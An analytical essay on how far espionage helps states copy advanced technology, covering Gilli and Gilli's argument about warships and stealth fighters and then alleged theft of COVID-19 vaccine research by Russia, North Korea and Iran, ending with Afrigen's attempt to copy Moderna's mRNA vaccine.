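The more complex a weapon is, the more industrial capability a state needs to copy it. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce could go from making cars to delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year, because cars and aircraft needed similar tools and skills. Today, three screw heads sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch make a stealth aircraft much easier to detect by radar, and ordinary factories have no reason to work that precisely. A state can therefore be good at making cars or airliner parts and still lack the absorptive capacity to copy a fighter.

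The Soviet Union learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers from the spy ring of John Walker, an American naval officer, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Gilli and Gilli reasonably take this as proof that the theft was of little use by itself. But the lack of a machine tool can be temporary if someone is willing to sell one. The Soviet Union illegally bought better machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, with controllers from Kongsberg of Norway. Soviet submarines became quieter in the 1980s, although experts disagreed about how much the new machines contributed.

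Gilli and Gilli also argue that the knowledge behind a weapon has become more tacit and now belongs to organizations more than to individuals. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, and more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. No single defector could explain more than a fraction of such a project. In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli added that stolen designs may include nothing about how to fit the components together.

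They conclude that copying saves less time and money than it used to. They don't claim that copying is impossible, and Mauro Gilli told Gady that having foreign designs is "much better" than not having them.

Their two main cases are a battleship and a fighter. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, whose speed and heavy guns made every other battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had held back research on turbines and long-range guns. Yet Germany had comparable ships within three to five years. Its civilian industry supplied much of what it needed, such as armor plate from the steelmaker Krupp. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets hit their targets at almost the same rate, 2.45 percent for the British and 2.3 percent for the Germans.

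The battleship case is weak evidence about theft, because Germany made so little use of what it knew. German yards had known about the new type of battleship since 1903 but kept developing old designs until late 1905. Germany's success does show that a strong industrial country could build the best weapon of the time without much help from its rival.

China had far more foreign help with its J-20, a fighter intended to match the American F-22. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon between 2007 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, hired foreign engineers and bought Russian engines. It began work in the late 1990s and put the J-20 into service in 2017, with an older engine than planned. It spent about $22 billion developing its own fighter engines between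 2010 and 2015, and one blew up in a ground test in 2015.

The 2019 paper's evidence that the J-20 fell short of the F-22 is good for the engines and weaker for the electronics. The paper has little information about the J-20's radar and computers, and its claim that these must lag is an inference from reports of trouble with the flight control software. China has since built the J-20 in large numbers and fitted it with Chinese engines, so some of the problems the paper described proved temporary.

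Gilli and Gilli also try to measure the benefit of copying. They cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, and say China saved 14 to 20 percent. But those prices imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent, which lower Chinese wages and an inferior aircraft could explain as easily as espionage could. They also note that each fighter took roughly 20 years from start to service, and conclude that China gained little.

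Comparing Chinese and American development times does not show how much time foreign knowledge saved China. The United States had already built several stealth aircraft when it developed the F-22, while China knew how to produce only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. If both countries took 20 years, foreign knowledge may have saved China a lot of time. Nobody knows how long China would have needed without it, or how much of the help came from hacking.

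The F-22 fighter offers a different test that avoids some of these difficulties. The United States stopped making it in 2011, and in 2017 its air force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, about a quarter of what it had paid for the original 194 aircraft. The air force and its contractors already owned the designs. The money would go largely on suppliers, tools and trained workers, which a thief would also have to find.

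The Soviet attempt to copy Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, ran into similar trouble. According to an opinion article in The Washington Post, Soviet spies obtained designs and blueprints, but Soviet metallurgy was not good enough to use them. The Soviet airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, first flew at the end of 1968, two months before Concorde, but its engineers could not make it reliable. It carried passengers for only about seven months, while Concorde stayed in service until 2003.

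### Objections to the comparison

Robert Farley, an American scholar of military affairs, objected that the battleship and the fighter are different kinds of innovation. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) reports his point that *Dreadnought* rearranged technologies that mostly existed already, while a stealth fighter depends on new ones. Germany may therefore have found copying easy because of the type of ship, regardless of the century. The objection has some force, but Germany also had to catch up in turbines and fire control, and it did so while both were advancing quickly.

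In a second reply to Farley in The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli point to how slowly stealth has spread. Its basic science dates from the 19th century, the first attempts to reduce radar reflections date from the Second World War, and a Soviet physicist published an explanation of how to reduce them. Mature technologies usually spread, yet few countries can build a stealth aircraft. This supports their view that published principles are far from enough. But most countries have never tried to build one, so the slow spread could also reflect cost or lack of interest.

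The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that if technical barriers were high enough to stop imitation, governments would not need nonproliferation treaties, and export controls would matter less. It adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which states get weapons and know-how from willing sellers. Khan's customers did this, as did the Soviet Union when it bought milling machines. China may be behind in engines partly because Western governments forbid their companies to sell it the best ones.

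The political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote that individual technologies are not hard to copy, and warned that weapons would become more "lootable" as armies relied more on commercial technology. Gilli and Gilli criticized his work, answering that military and civilian industry have grown so far apart that skill in one no longer carries over to the other. In *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange with Gilli and Gilli in the journal *International Security*, Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the pair's article.

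Much depends on the weapon. Stealth coatings have few civilian uses, which supports Gilli and Gilli's argument. But a small drone can use the same camera, satellite navigation and radio as a commercial product, so Horowitz's warning looks better founded for small drones.

### Weapons that need only be good enough

Gilli and Gilli write about state-of-the-art weapons and judge the J-20 by whether it equals the F-22. That is a sensible test for an air-superiority fighter, because a slightly inferior one may be shot down before its pilot sees the enemy. Many other weapons are useful even if a rival has better ones. The Soviet bomb of 1949 copied a four-year-old design but still ended the American nuclear monopoly. Pakistan's centrifuges were well behind URENCO's newest machines, but a country that wants a few bombs can make up for inefficient centrifuges by building more.

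Old designs for such weapons are still worth stealing, and a program that copies them can tolerate mistakes that would ruin a fighter jet. Building these weapons also takes less industrial capacity, though Libya's experience shows that it still takes some.

Gady put a version of this objection to the pair, saying that a long-range anti-ship missile costs between a few hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million, while the American aircraft carrier it might sink costs over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli called the objection valid but replied that the United States can do the same, and that China wouldn't be building its own carriers, submarines and fighters if it thought missiles were enough. That may be a good answer for China, which wants to be a great naval power, but a state that only wants to inflict heavy losses on an attacker doesn't need carriers.

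In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and that the debate about drone warfare had "almost completely faded away." Russia and Ukraine have since used drones in enormous numbers, many of them cheap and easy to shoot down. Gilli was wrong because he judged drones by how well each one survives. An attacker who can accept losing most of his drones needs only enough of them to get through, and his engineers can leave out much of what makes an advanced aircraft hard to copy.

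## Did Russia's Sputnik V vaccine draw on stolen research?

On August 11, 2020, Russia became the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine, Sputnik V, for public use. Less than four weeks earlier, Britain, the United States and Canada had accused Russian intelligence of trying to steal vaccine research. A British newspaper later claimed that Russia had copied Sputnik V from the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine. The three governments made a detailed case that Russian hackers attacked vaccine developers, but nobody has shown publicly what the hackers took. The claim of copying is probably wrong, because Sputnik V's developer, the state-run Gamaleya center in Moscow, had already tested a very similar vaccine against another coronavirus.

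### The warning of July 2020

The three governments blamed a hacking group known as APT29 or Cozy Bear. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in its *Advisory* (2020) that the group was almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services. It said the group had attacked vaccine developers in all three countries throughout 2020, and that the purpose was "highly likely" to be stealing information about developing and testing vaccines. The American National Security Agency (NSA) and Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE (2020), agreed that APT29 was responsible, and CSE thought it "very likely" that the hackers wanted to steal research.

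Neither the British nor the Canadian announcement named a victim or a stolen document. The UK government's *UK condemns Russian Intelligence Services over vaccine cyber attacks* (2020) went a little further, saying that the Russian services "have been collecting information" on vaccine research. This could mean anything from a laboratory's test results to an employee's email.

A figure of 95 percent has added to the confusion. IPWatchdog reported that the NCSC was at least 95 percent certain that APT29 belonged to Russian intelligence. James Brokenshire, then Britain's security minister, used a similar figure for his confidence that Russian state hackers had targeted drug companies, but neither figure is the probability that a theft succeeded.

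Officials suggested at the time that the attacks had not been hugely successful, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*. The NSA thought the hackers meant to speed up Russia's own vaccine rather than sabotage others'. Russia called the accusations "groundless," according to DW's *Russian hackers accused of targeting vaccine research* (2020).

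### The claim that a spy stole the AstraZeneca design

In October 2021 The Sun, a British tabloid, reported that Russia had stolen the AstraZeneca "blueprint" and used it to help create Sputnik V. Its unnamed sources said the security services had told ministers they had proof. *Russia furiously denies stealing AstraZeneca 'blueprint' to make Sputnik V COVID-19 vaccine* (Meyer, 2021) quotes The Sun as saying that a foreign agent stole the data "in person." The Sun tied this to the July 2020 warning, but that warning was about hackers, so it does not corroborate an in-person theft. Gizmodo noted that the story gave no further detail of the alleged espionage.

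The British government neither confirmed nor denied the story. Taylor (2021) reported in *Minister refuses to deny whether Russian spies 'stole' Oxford vaccine blueprint* that Damian Hinds, a Home Office minister, spoke about industrial espionage in general but would not discuss the case. The prime minister's spokesman and AstraZeneca also declined to discuss it. Governments usually refuse to discuss intelligence whether or not a story is true, so the government's silence is not evidence either way.

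The Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), the state fund that financed and marketed Sputnik V, denied the allegations. According to Interfax's *RDIF dismisses UK tabloid's allegations of using AstraZeneca's formula* (2021), the fund said the story made no scientific sense because the two vaccines used different technology.

The Daily Express, which had repeated The Sun's claim, soon published a correction. Russian state media presented it as an admission that there had been no theft, but The Insider's *Russian media claim British newspaper has denied Russian spies swiped AstraZeneca's blueprints* showed that they had misread it. The Express withdrew the claim that Russia had copied the formula but kept reporting that a spy had stolen the blueprints. The correction is not much help in judging the copying claim either, because the Express gave an odd reason for it, that the identity of Sputnik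 V's inventor was public knowledge.

### Two different vaccines

Sputnik V and the AstraZeneca vaccine are both viral-vector vaccines, which use a harmless virus to carry a gene into the body. The developers alter an adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds, so that it cannot multiply, and add the gene for the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter human cells. After an injection, some of the recipient's cells take in the altered virus and use the gene to make the spike protein. The immune system learns to recognize the protein and can respond faster to a coronavirus infection.

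The body may also become immune to the carrier virus, making a second dose of the same carrier less effective. To avoid this, Gamaleya used two human adenoviruses, type 26 (Ad26) for the first dose and type 5 (Ad5) for the second, three weeks later. The team's first report on its human trials, *Safety and immunogenicity of an rAd26 and rAd5 vector-based heterologous prime-boost COVID-19* (Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues, 2020), found that antibodies against one carrier did not block the other. AstraZeneca used the same chimpanzee adenovirus for both doses. This avoids a different problem, immunity from past infection, because few people have been exposed to that virus.

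Sputnik V's carriers are closer to those used by the American company Johnson & Johnson (Ad26) and the Chinese company CanSino (Ad5) than to AstraZeneca's. A design stolen from either company would have fit Gamaleya's work better than one stolen from AstraZeneca.

Gamaleya didn't need their carriers, though, because it had its own. Its Ebola vaccine, which Russia licensed in 2015, already used a different carrier for each dose. Its next project was a vaccine against Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by another coronavirus. That vaccine used the same two carriers as Sputnik V, with the MERS spike gene inside. Preliminary results from a study of more than 100 people showed an antibody response in all of them. Logunov and colleagues used those results to decide how many volunteers they needed for their COVID-19 trials.

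RDIF had a financial interest in Sputnik V when it cited this history in 2021. But Logunov and colleagues had described the Ebola and MERS vaccines in September 2020, more than a year before The Sun's story, so Gamaleya did not make them up to answer the charge.

### The order of events

Gamaleya was already working on a prototype by early March 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, according to Baraniuk's BMJ article *Covid-19* (March 2021). Bloomberg News' *How Russia Shortened the Covid Vaccine Race to Declare Victory* (2020) reported that scientists there took only a few weeks to adapt the MERS vaccine. They tested the new vaccine on mice, guinea pigs and monkeys. Then the center's director and leading scientists injected themselves, and RDIF head Kirill Dmitriev and his family had their shots in April.

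The formal trials enrolled 76 volunteers between June 18 and August 3, and Russia registered the vaccine eight days later. Oxford began its human trial in late April, so it had no human trial results to steal when Gamaleya chose its design.

If adapting the MERS vaccine took a few weeks, even a perfect set of AstraZeneca documents could have saved at most those few weeks of design work. It would have saved less, because the documents described a different carrier.

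The dates do not rule out theft entirely. The Sun's story is too vague to show when the alleged spy acted. *Hackers Look to Steal COVID-19 Vaccine Research*, a trade-press report reposted by HKCERT, says the hacking began in April, which would be after the prototype existed. But the NCSC wrote of attacks "throughout 2020," so some may have come earlier. Most of the early dates also come from people at Gamaleya and RDIF, who wanted to be admired for their speed.

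Russia registered Sputnik V before starting the large trial that other countries waited for, which explains the early date without espionage. It had no scientific lead over its rivals. In the autumn of 2020 the head of Airfinity, a London firm tracking vaccine development, judged Russia "a little bit behind the leading Western candidates." Russian officials expected wide distribution late that year or early the next, at roughly the same time as rival vaccines.

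The vaccine turned out to work. Interim results from nearly 20,000 people put its effectiveness against symptomatic infection at 91.6 percent, though outside scientists complained that Gamaleya did not release its full data.

### Could other stolen data have helped?

The Insider objects that RDIF answered only part of the charge. Gamaleya had used human adenoviruses for years, but stolen blueprints might still have helped it adapt them to the new coronavirus. The Insider adds that nobody has verified this. The objection is fair, because besides a carrier virus, a vaccine program needs laboratory tests (assays) to measure the immune response, a safe and effective dose, a trial plan and a way to make the product in bulk. A thief could use a rival's records on any of these without leaving a trace in the vaccine's basic design.

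Gamaleya needed some of this material less than the rest. It registered its own antibody test for clinical use on May 18, 2020, a month before the trials began, and it used the MERS results to plan the trials. Logunov and colleagues say they based the dose on animal studies, but they had not published those studies, so outsiders cannot check whether anything else influenced the choice.

The best test for direct copying is to compare the two vaccines' spike genes. Many different DNA sequences produce the same protein, and vaccine designers usually rewrite the natural gene so that human cells make more of the protein. The rewritten gene is nearly 4,000 letters long. If Sputnik V's version matched AstraZeneca's in places where the designers had a free choice, it would be strong evidence of copying, unless both teams had used the same software. Scientists can read the sequence from a leftover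 vial, without access to secret files. A mismatch would clear Gamaleya of copying the gene but not of using other data.

An investigator would need evidence from inside Russia to show that Gamaleya used stolen trial, assay or manufacturing data. A defector might describe receiving AstraZeneca's files, as Soviet scientists eventually described receiving American bomb research. Laboratory notebooks might show Gamaleya suddenly adopting a method it had never tried. Neither The Sun nor the British government produced such evidence. Gamaleya's scientists had the skill to use such files, but they could also have developed the vaccine without them.

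### The trouble with the second dose

Russia's main difficulty came after it had developed the vaccine. The table compares promises with output, using counts from Bloomberg News, Meduza's *That booster shot is a doozy* (2020), a Reuters story the Inquirer published as *Big promises, few doses* (2021), and Aris's *Russia has met only 8% of export orders for Sputnik V vaccine* (2021). The figures for Turkey and India come from the Egypt Independent and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

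| Date | Promise, plan or order | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 10 million doses a month by December | Fewer than 150,000 doses made so far | Bloomberg News |
| December 2020 | 2 million doses within days | About 500,000 two-dose sets made | Meduza |
| May 2021 | Enough for 800 million people during 2021, including production abroad | 33 million two-dose sets made in Russia | Inquirer |
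| May 2021 | 205 million doses ordered for export | 8 percent delivered | Aris |
| June 2021 | 50 million doses for Turkey, due within about six months of April | 400,000 delivered | Egypt Independent |
| October 2021 | 125 million two-dose sets for India | Fewer than 1 million administered | Honolulu Star-Advertiser |

The Indian figure reflects weak demand as well as short supply. Stronski (2021) notes in *What Went Wrong With Russia's Sputnik V Vaccine Rollout?* that one Indian distributor had imported 3 million vials but administered less than a third of them. Sputnik V cost nearly 50 percent more than the AstraZeneca vaccine on India's private market, and some clinics canceled their orders.

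Elsewhere the shortage was mostly of the second dose. In December 2020 an executive at one Russian manufacturer told Meduza that every producer could make the first dose and several million were in stock, but the second was in short supply. Argentina had received 7.8 million first doses but only 1.5 million second doses by mid-June 2021, according to The Moscow Times' *Argentina, Mexico Face Second-Dose Shortages of Russia’s Sputnik V Vaccine*. Some Argentines waited 12 weeks for a second shot.

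Gamaleya used a different virus as the carrier in each dose, which doubled the work of making the vaccine. "You actually have to make two different drugs," said Dmitry Morozov, head of the manufacturer Biocad. Vikram Punia, founder of the Russian drug company Pharmasyntez, told The Moscow Times (2021) that the doses needed separate factories, or at least separate sections, to keep one virus from contaminating the other, as well as separate teams. Punia said he could buy equipment and build plants, but Russia did not have many competent biotechnology staff.

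A third manufacturer, R-Pharm, built a plant near Moscow with more than 200 bioreactors, the vessels in which the vaccine's cells grow. Its chief executive, Alexei Repik, said his staff were at first learning from scratch and worked as if "blindfolded." Each batch took about a month and a half, and staff threw it away if it did not match a reference sample. R-Pharm started growing cells in November 2020 and had planned to make 10 million doses a month, but by late March it had made fewer than 1 million.

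AstraZeneca was producing far more of its vaccine than Russia was of Sputnik V, so its manufacturing files might have contained useful advice on growing cells or purifying a virus. But they covered only a chimpanzee virus, while the Russian factories were struggling most with Ad5. R-Pharm was making Sputnik V with official approval, had a sample to check its work against, and could presumably ask Gamaleya questions, yet it still needed months of practice. A stolen file about a different vaccine would probably have helped it less than Gamaleya could.

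Stolen files would have helped even less with the other shortages. Russian producers were competing with the rest of the world for equipment and raw materials, and they had too few trained workers. By May 2021, Morozov said producers had solved the technical problems and output had risen sharply. Yet in August, Turkey's health minister said the country still couldn't start using Sputnik V because it lacked the second doses.

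Russia also found ways to avoid making the second dose. In May 2021 it introduced the first dose alone as a complete vaccine, Sputnik Light. It also joined AstraZeneca in openly testing a combination of their vaccines. RDIF presented this as a way to make AstraZeneca's vaccine more effective, but two people familiar with Russia's strategy told Reuters that it was meant to ease the production problems. If so, Russia wanted AstraZeneca's finished doses, which stolen documents could not replace.

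### Russia and mRNA vaccines

Two of the leading Western vaccines in 2020, from Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech, delivered the instructions for making the spike protein as messenger RNA (mRNA) inside tiny particles of fat, without a carrier virus. Gamaleya's experience in growing adenoviruses would have helped little in producing these vaccines, so stolen mRNA research would have been a harder test of Russia's ability to absorb foreign knowledge.

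By March 2021, eight months after the Western warning, Russia had approved three COVID-19 vaccines of its own, none of which used mRNA. Besides Sputnik V, it had approved EpiVacCorona, which contains synthetic fragments of viral protein, and CoviVac, which contains whole inactivated virus. Like Sputnik V, CoviVac came from an institute with long experience of making vaccines, the Chumakov center, which had worked on polio vaccine during the Cold War.

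Russia's lack of an mRNA vaccine in early 2021 is what one would expect whether it had stolen mRNA research and could not use it or had stolen none. The three governments did not say publicly whether the hackers had reached an mRNA developer. Russia had little reason to start again with unfamiliar technology once Sputnik V worked. Eight months was also very little time to build an mRNA industry, although a South African team later copied Moderna's vaccine without the company's help.

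## Did hacking vaccine developers help North Korea or Iran?

North Korea had no COVID-19 vaccine of its own when it announced its first outbreak in May 2022, about a year and a half after security companies had accused its hackers of attacking vaccine developers. Iran did develop several vaccines, but its vaccine institutes, foreign partners and published science are enough to explain them. There is no good evidence that hacking sped up a vaccine or drug in either country, though North Korea may not have wanted the research for a vaccine.

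Microsoft's *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (2020) blamed one Russian and two North Korean groups for attacks on seven companies working on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Most of the attacks failed but a few succeeded, according to the trade publication MSSP Alert. The Russian security company Kaspersky, in *Never enough* (2020), attributed break-ins at a drug company and a health ministry body to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. South Korea's intelligence service stopped other attempts to hack the country's drugmakers, DW reported. In April 2020, hackers linked to Iran sent a fake login page to an executive at Gilead Sciences, the American maker of the antiviral drug remdesivir. Reuters, in a story Fox Business ran as *Iran-linked hackers targeted Gilead Sciences*, could not determine whether the attempt succeeded, and Iran denied involvement. None of the accusers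 showed publicly what research, if any, the hackers took.

### North Korea's claim to have a vaccine

On July 18, 2020, North Korea's State Commission of Science and Technology announced on its website that clinical trials of a domestic vaccine had begun. The Korea Times (2020) reported that an institute under the Academy of Medical Science was leading the work, using ACE2, the protein on human cells to which the coronavirus attaches. Most of the leading foreign vaccines used the virus's own spike protein instead. Business Standard's *Kaspersky reveals two APT incidents related to vaccine research* dates the first of the two break-ins Kaspersky reported to September 25, two months after the announcement, so neither can have supplied the design.

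The trials could not have shown whether the vaccine prevented disease, because North Korea claimed to have no cases. According to Quartz, the commission said it would have to test effectiveness abroad. It also claimed to be "in talks" with three global drug companies about a trial, according to Daily NK, a Seoul news site with anonymous sources inside North Korea. CNN (2020) thought the announcement could appear dubious. NK News' *Why the world shouldn’t dismiss North Korea’s COVID-19 vaccine trials* argued that the country had been investing more in research and might really be running the trials. An early trial is plausible, since injecting a few dozen volunteers is much easier than making doses for 25 million people.

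The most direct claim that North Korea used stolen research comes from a single anonymous source, who told Daily NK in early 2021 that vaccine developers were using manufacturing know-how that hackers had stolen late the previous year. A new hacking unit, Bureau 325, supposedly reported its finds to the leader's sister, Kim Yo Jong. According to the source, the developers had "secured enough know-how through hacking, but they don't have the capacity to produce" vaccines, and they carried on because Kim Jong Un had ordered a domestic vaccine and they had to show him something.

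If the source was right, this is a clear case of stolen research reaching a program that could not absorb it. But parts of the account are odd. It lists a research center at Kim Il Sung University as the main developer, not the institute in the 2020 announcement. According to the account, the final trials were taking place on people with suspected COVID-19, but trials of whether a vaccine prevents a disease use people who do not yet have it. A South Korean security specialist told Daily NK that North Korea had possibly taken some data, but that it was hard to confirm what.

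There is no sign that North Korea ever approved a domestic COVID-19 vaccine or made one in quantity.

### The outbreak of May 2022

By June 14, 2022, a month after North Korea announced its outbreak, state media had counted more than 4.5 million cases. Voice of America's *North Korea COVID-19 Vaccination Plan Facing Challenges* (2022) reported that the government had set up more than 11,300 temporary quarantine wards. The government also relied on lockdowns, masks and fever screening, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *Fortress North Korea and the battle against COVID-19*. On May 24, state media questioned whether COVID-19 vaccines were of much use, The Korea Times (2022) reported. A government with its own vaccine ready would hardly have cast doubt on vaccines during an outbreak.

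North Korea's vaccine doses came from China. NK News' *Gavi 'understands' North Korea administering COVID-19 vaccines from China* reported in June that the global vaccine alliance Gavi "understands" that North Korea had accepted Chinese vaccines and begun to use them. Gavi did not say how many or of what type. Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun, in *North Korea 'using Chinese, Russian vaccines to battle COVID-19'*, cited a trade official with ties to Pyongyang who said that vaccination began later, at the end of August, and used Russian vaccines as well. In September, Kim said the country must secure medical supplies "even if we have to import them."

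A survey inside the country broadly supports these reports. The George W. Bush Institute's *Behind Shuttered Borders* describes conversations with 100 North Koreans in late 2023. Of the 61 who had been vaccinated, 82 percent had their first shot after May 2022. Soldiers said they received three shots of a Chinese vaccine that year. The interviewers found people through acquaintances, so the percentages may not hold for the whole population. A few respondents may have had earlier shots, but that is not evidence of a domestic vaccine. Reuters, in a story carried by Thai PBS World, noted reports that some border officials had been vaccinated before the outbreak.

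### Why North Korea could not make a vaccine

North Korea used to make vaccines. 38 North's *North Korea's Vaccination Capabilities* (2021) describes three plants, the first founded in 1946, that together produced ten kinds. Their capacity declined during the economic crisis of the mid-1990s, and the country now gets most of its vaccines through UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. But during a measles campaign in 2007, its health workers injected an average of 3.3 million people a day for three days, so North Korea could have distributed a domestic vaccine if it had made one that ordinary refrigerators could store.

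North Korea's shortages of much older vaccines show how little it could make by 2022. WHO and UNICEF's *Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2026) records that the country had no BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, for all of that year, and did not vaccinate the babies born in 2022 until March 2023. It also went twelve months without its usual stocks of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. North Korea's own plants had once produced both vaccines, using methods that are decades old and widely published. When the border closure disrupted imports, those plants evidently could not fill the gap.

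The closed border may also have kept out raw materials that a working plant would need, so the shortages do not prove that the staff had lost their skills. Equipment was also scarce. In 2024 the WHO needed an exemption from United Nations sanctions to send about $43,000 worth of centrifuges, shakers, microscopes and other laboratory gear, according to NK News' *WHO receives sanctions exemption to send vaccine equipment to North Korea* (2024). Whatever the causes, a program that cannot keep up its supply of BCG is unlikely to turn stolen files into a COVID-19 vaccine.

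### Other reasons to steal vaccine data

North Korea may have wanted the data for something other than making a vaccine. If so, its lack of a vaccine isn't evidence of how well it absorbs stolen research. Its hackers have long raised money for the state. Kaspersky found that the malware in the health ministry's network had the same infection scheme as malware Lazarus had used against cryptocurrency businesses. This suggests that the same people carried out both attacks, but not that they had the same purpose. Outsiders would have almost no way to detect a private sale of vaccine data. Extortion is less likely, because a victim would have received a demand, and the public accusations are of espionage.

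North Korea may also have wanted to learn which foreign vaccine to accept. In 2021 it turned down AstraZeneca's vaccine, reportedly over side effects, and 3 million doses from the Chinese company Sinovac. Lee Wootae of the Korea Institute for National Unification, a South Korean research body, said Pyongyang wanted American vaccines such as Pfizer's, according to Good Morning America's *North Korea remains unvaccinated 2 years into pandemic*. The Yomiuri's source said much the same, while another expert thought the shipments on offer were too small. Unpublished trial results would interest a government that preferred certain vaccines, although it could have formed those preferences from news reports.

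These motives weaken the case for treating North Korea's hacking as a failed attempt to copy a vaccine, but they do not eliminate it, because the state announced a vaccine project and would presumably have given its developers anything useful. The developers did not produce a vaccine in the 22 months between the announcement and the outbreak, whatever stolen material reached them. Nobody outside the country knows whether they received a complete manufacturing process or a few emails.

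### Iran's domestic vaccines

Iran was far better placed than North Korea to use stolen vaccine research. It received its first COVID-19 vaccines in March 2021 and had given about 75 percent of its people a primary course by January 2022, according to *An overview of Iran's actions in response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. That figure includes imported doses, but Iran also developed the capacity to make seven vaccines at home. Five of the main ones are listed below.

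| Vaccine | How it works | Iranian developer | Foreign partner | Emergency approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIran Barekat | Whole inactivated virus | Shifa Pharmed | None known | June 2021 |
| PastoCovac | Piece of the spike protein joined to tetanus toxoid | Pasteur Institute of Iran | Finlay Institute, Cuba | Mid-2021 |
| Fakhravac | Whole inactivated virus | Stem Cell Technology Research Center | None known | September 2021 |
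| SpikoGen | Spike protein | CinnaGen | Vaxine, Australia | October 2021 |
| Razi Cov Pars | Spike protein, as two injections and a nasal spray | Razi Vaccine and Serum Research Institute | None known | October 2021 |

Barekat's developers grew the coronavirus in a standard line of monkey cells, killed it with a chemical and added alum, a common ingredient that strengthens the immune response. *An overview on inactivated and live‐attenuated SARS‐CoV‐2 vaccines* describes these steps, which follow one of the oldest ways to make a viral vaccine. Iran had one of the first large outbreaks outside China, so its laboratories could get the virus from local patients.

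Cuba openly supplied Iran with the technology for PastoCovac. *Lessons from COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the two countries had cooperated since an earlier transfer of hepatitis B vaccine technology. They also shared the final trials of PastoCovac. SpikoGen came from a similar partnership, between Vaxine and CinnaGen, according to *Variants of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) and Vaccine Effectiveness*. The same paper reports that another vaccine, Fakhravac, left the market because too few people wanted it.

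Razi Cov Pars is the most interesting case because Razi developed a newer kind of vaccine without a known foreign partner. But Razi had been making vaccines for about a century, and Chinese scientists had published the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020. In *Safety and Efficacy of Combined Intramuscular/Intranasal RAZI-COV PARS Vaccine Candidate Against SARS-CoV-2*, Razi's team reported testing the vaccine on mice, hamsters, guinea pigs and rabbits, with the institute's own immune-boosting ingredient. The first human trial began on January 29, 2021, according to *A Comprehensive Review of the Protein Subunit Vaccines Against COVID-19*. Moderna's had begun more than ten months earlier. If Razi had access to stolen research, the research did not obviously speed up its work.

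None of the five vaccines uses mRNA or a carrier virus, the technologies behind the Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca vaccines. Gilead, the company Reuters named as a target, was working on a drug and had no COVID-19 vaccine. As with Sputnik V, stolen test methods or trial plans could have helped without affecting the vaccines' designs. But nobody has produced evidence that Iranian developers had such material, and they had the knowledge, people and factories to do the work without it.

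Iranian companies also made generic remdesivir during the pandemic, but they could have learned how from scientific journals, where Gilead's chemists had published ways of making the drug in 2016 and 2017. A Bangladeshi company was selling its own version by May 2020, within weeks of the attempt to hack Gilead. The executive whom the hackers targeted worked in legal and corporate affairs, so a stolen password would more likely have exposed contracts and correspondence than laboratory methods. Reuters could not establish what the hackers were after, according to a version of its story on Shabtab News.

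Remdesivir is a small molecule, so it is much easier to copy than a vaccine. A competent chemist who follows a published method can use standard instruments to check whether the product is identical to Gilead's, but may still struggle to make it cheaply or in bulk.

### Afrigen's copy of the Moderna vaccine

An mRNA vaccine is harder to check in this way, because the fat particles that carry the mRNA vary in size and contents. Two batches made from the same written formula can differ in how well they work or how long they keep. Manufacturers therefore have to control each production step as well as test the finished product, and much of the skill is in noticing when a step is going wrong.

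Afrigen Biologics, a small company in Cape Town, set out to make an mRNA vaccine without help from the firms that had invented it. On June 21, 2021, the WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool, which arranges licenses for poorer countries, chose Afrigen as the center of a program to spread mRNA technology. Afrigen based its vaccine on Moderna's, using what Scrip's *Yes We Can* called "recipes" in the public domain.

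Afrigen did the laboratory work quickly. By early February 2022, a little over seven months after its selection, it had made its first batches, measured in microliters, with the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. In The Express Tribune's *In world first, South Africa's Afrigen makes mRNA Covid vaccine*, Afrigen's managing director, Petro Terblanche, said the company hoped to have a batch fit for human trials by November 2022.

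South Africa's medicines regulator did not certify Afrigen to make such material until May 2026. *'Failure was Never an Option'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the regulator approved Afrigen's mRNA plant under Good Manufacturing Practice, the quality rules for making medicines, to make products for the first two phases of human trials but not for general sale. The approval came almost five years after the program began and three and a half years after the date Terblanche had hoped for. It does not show that the plant has made any trial doses.

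Afrigen had plenty of expert help in the meantime. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases agreed in 2022 to share its knowledge, including how to formulate the fat particles, and Afrigen planned to send staff to the institute's Vaccine Research Center in Maryland. Terblanche said this would speed up production of the first clinical-grade material, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. The center had helped to design Moderna's vaccine, so Afrigen could question some of the people who knew the original, even though Moderna did not take part. Two Belgian companies, Univercells and eTheRNA, also joined to develop and produce the vaccine (Sheridan, 2022, *Afrigen, Univercells, Etherna collaborate on African-owned mRNA COVID-19 vaccine*).

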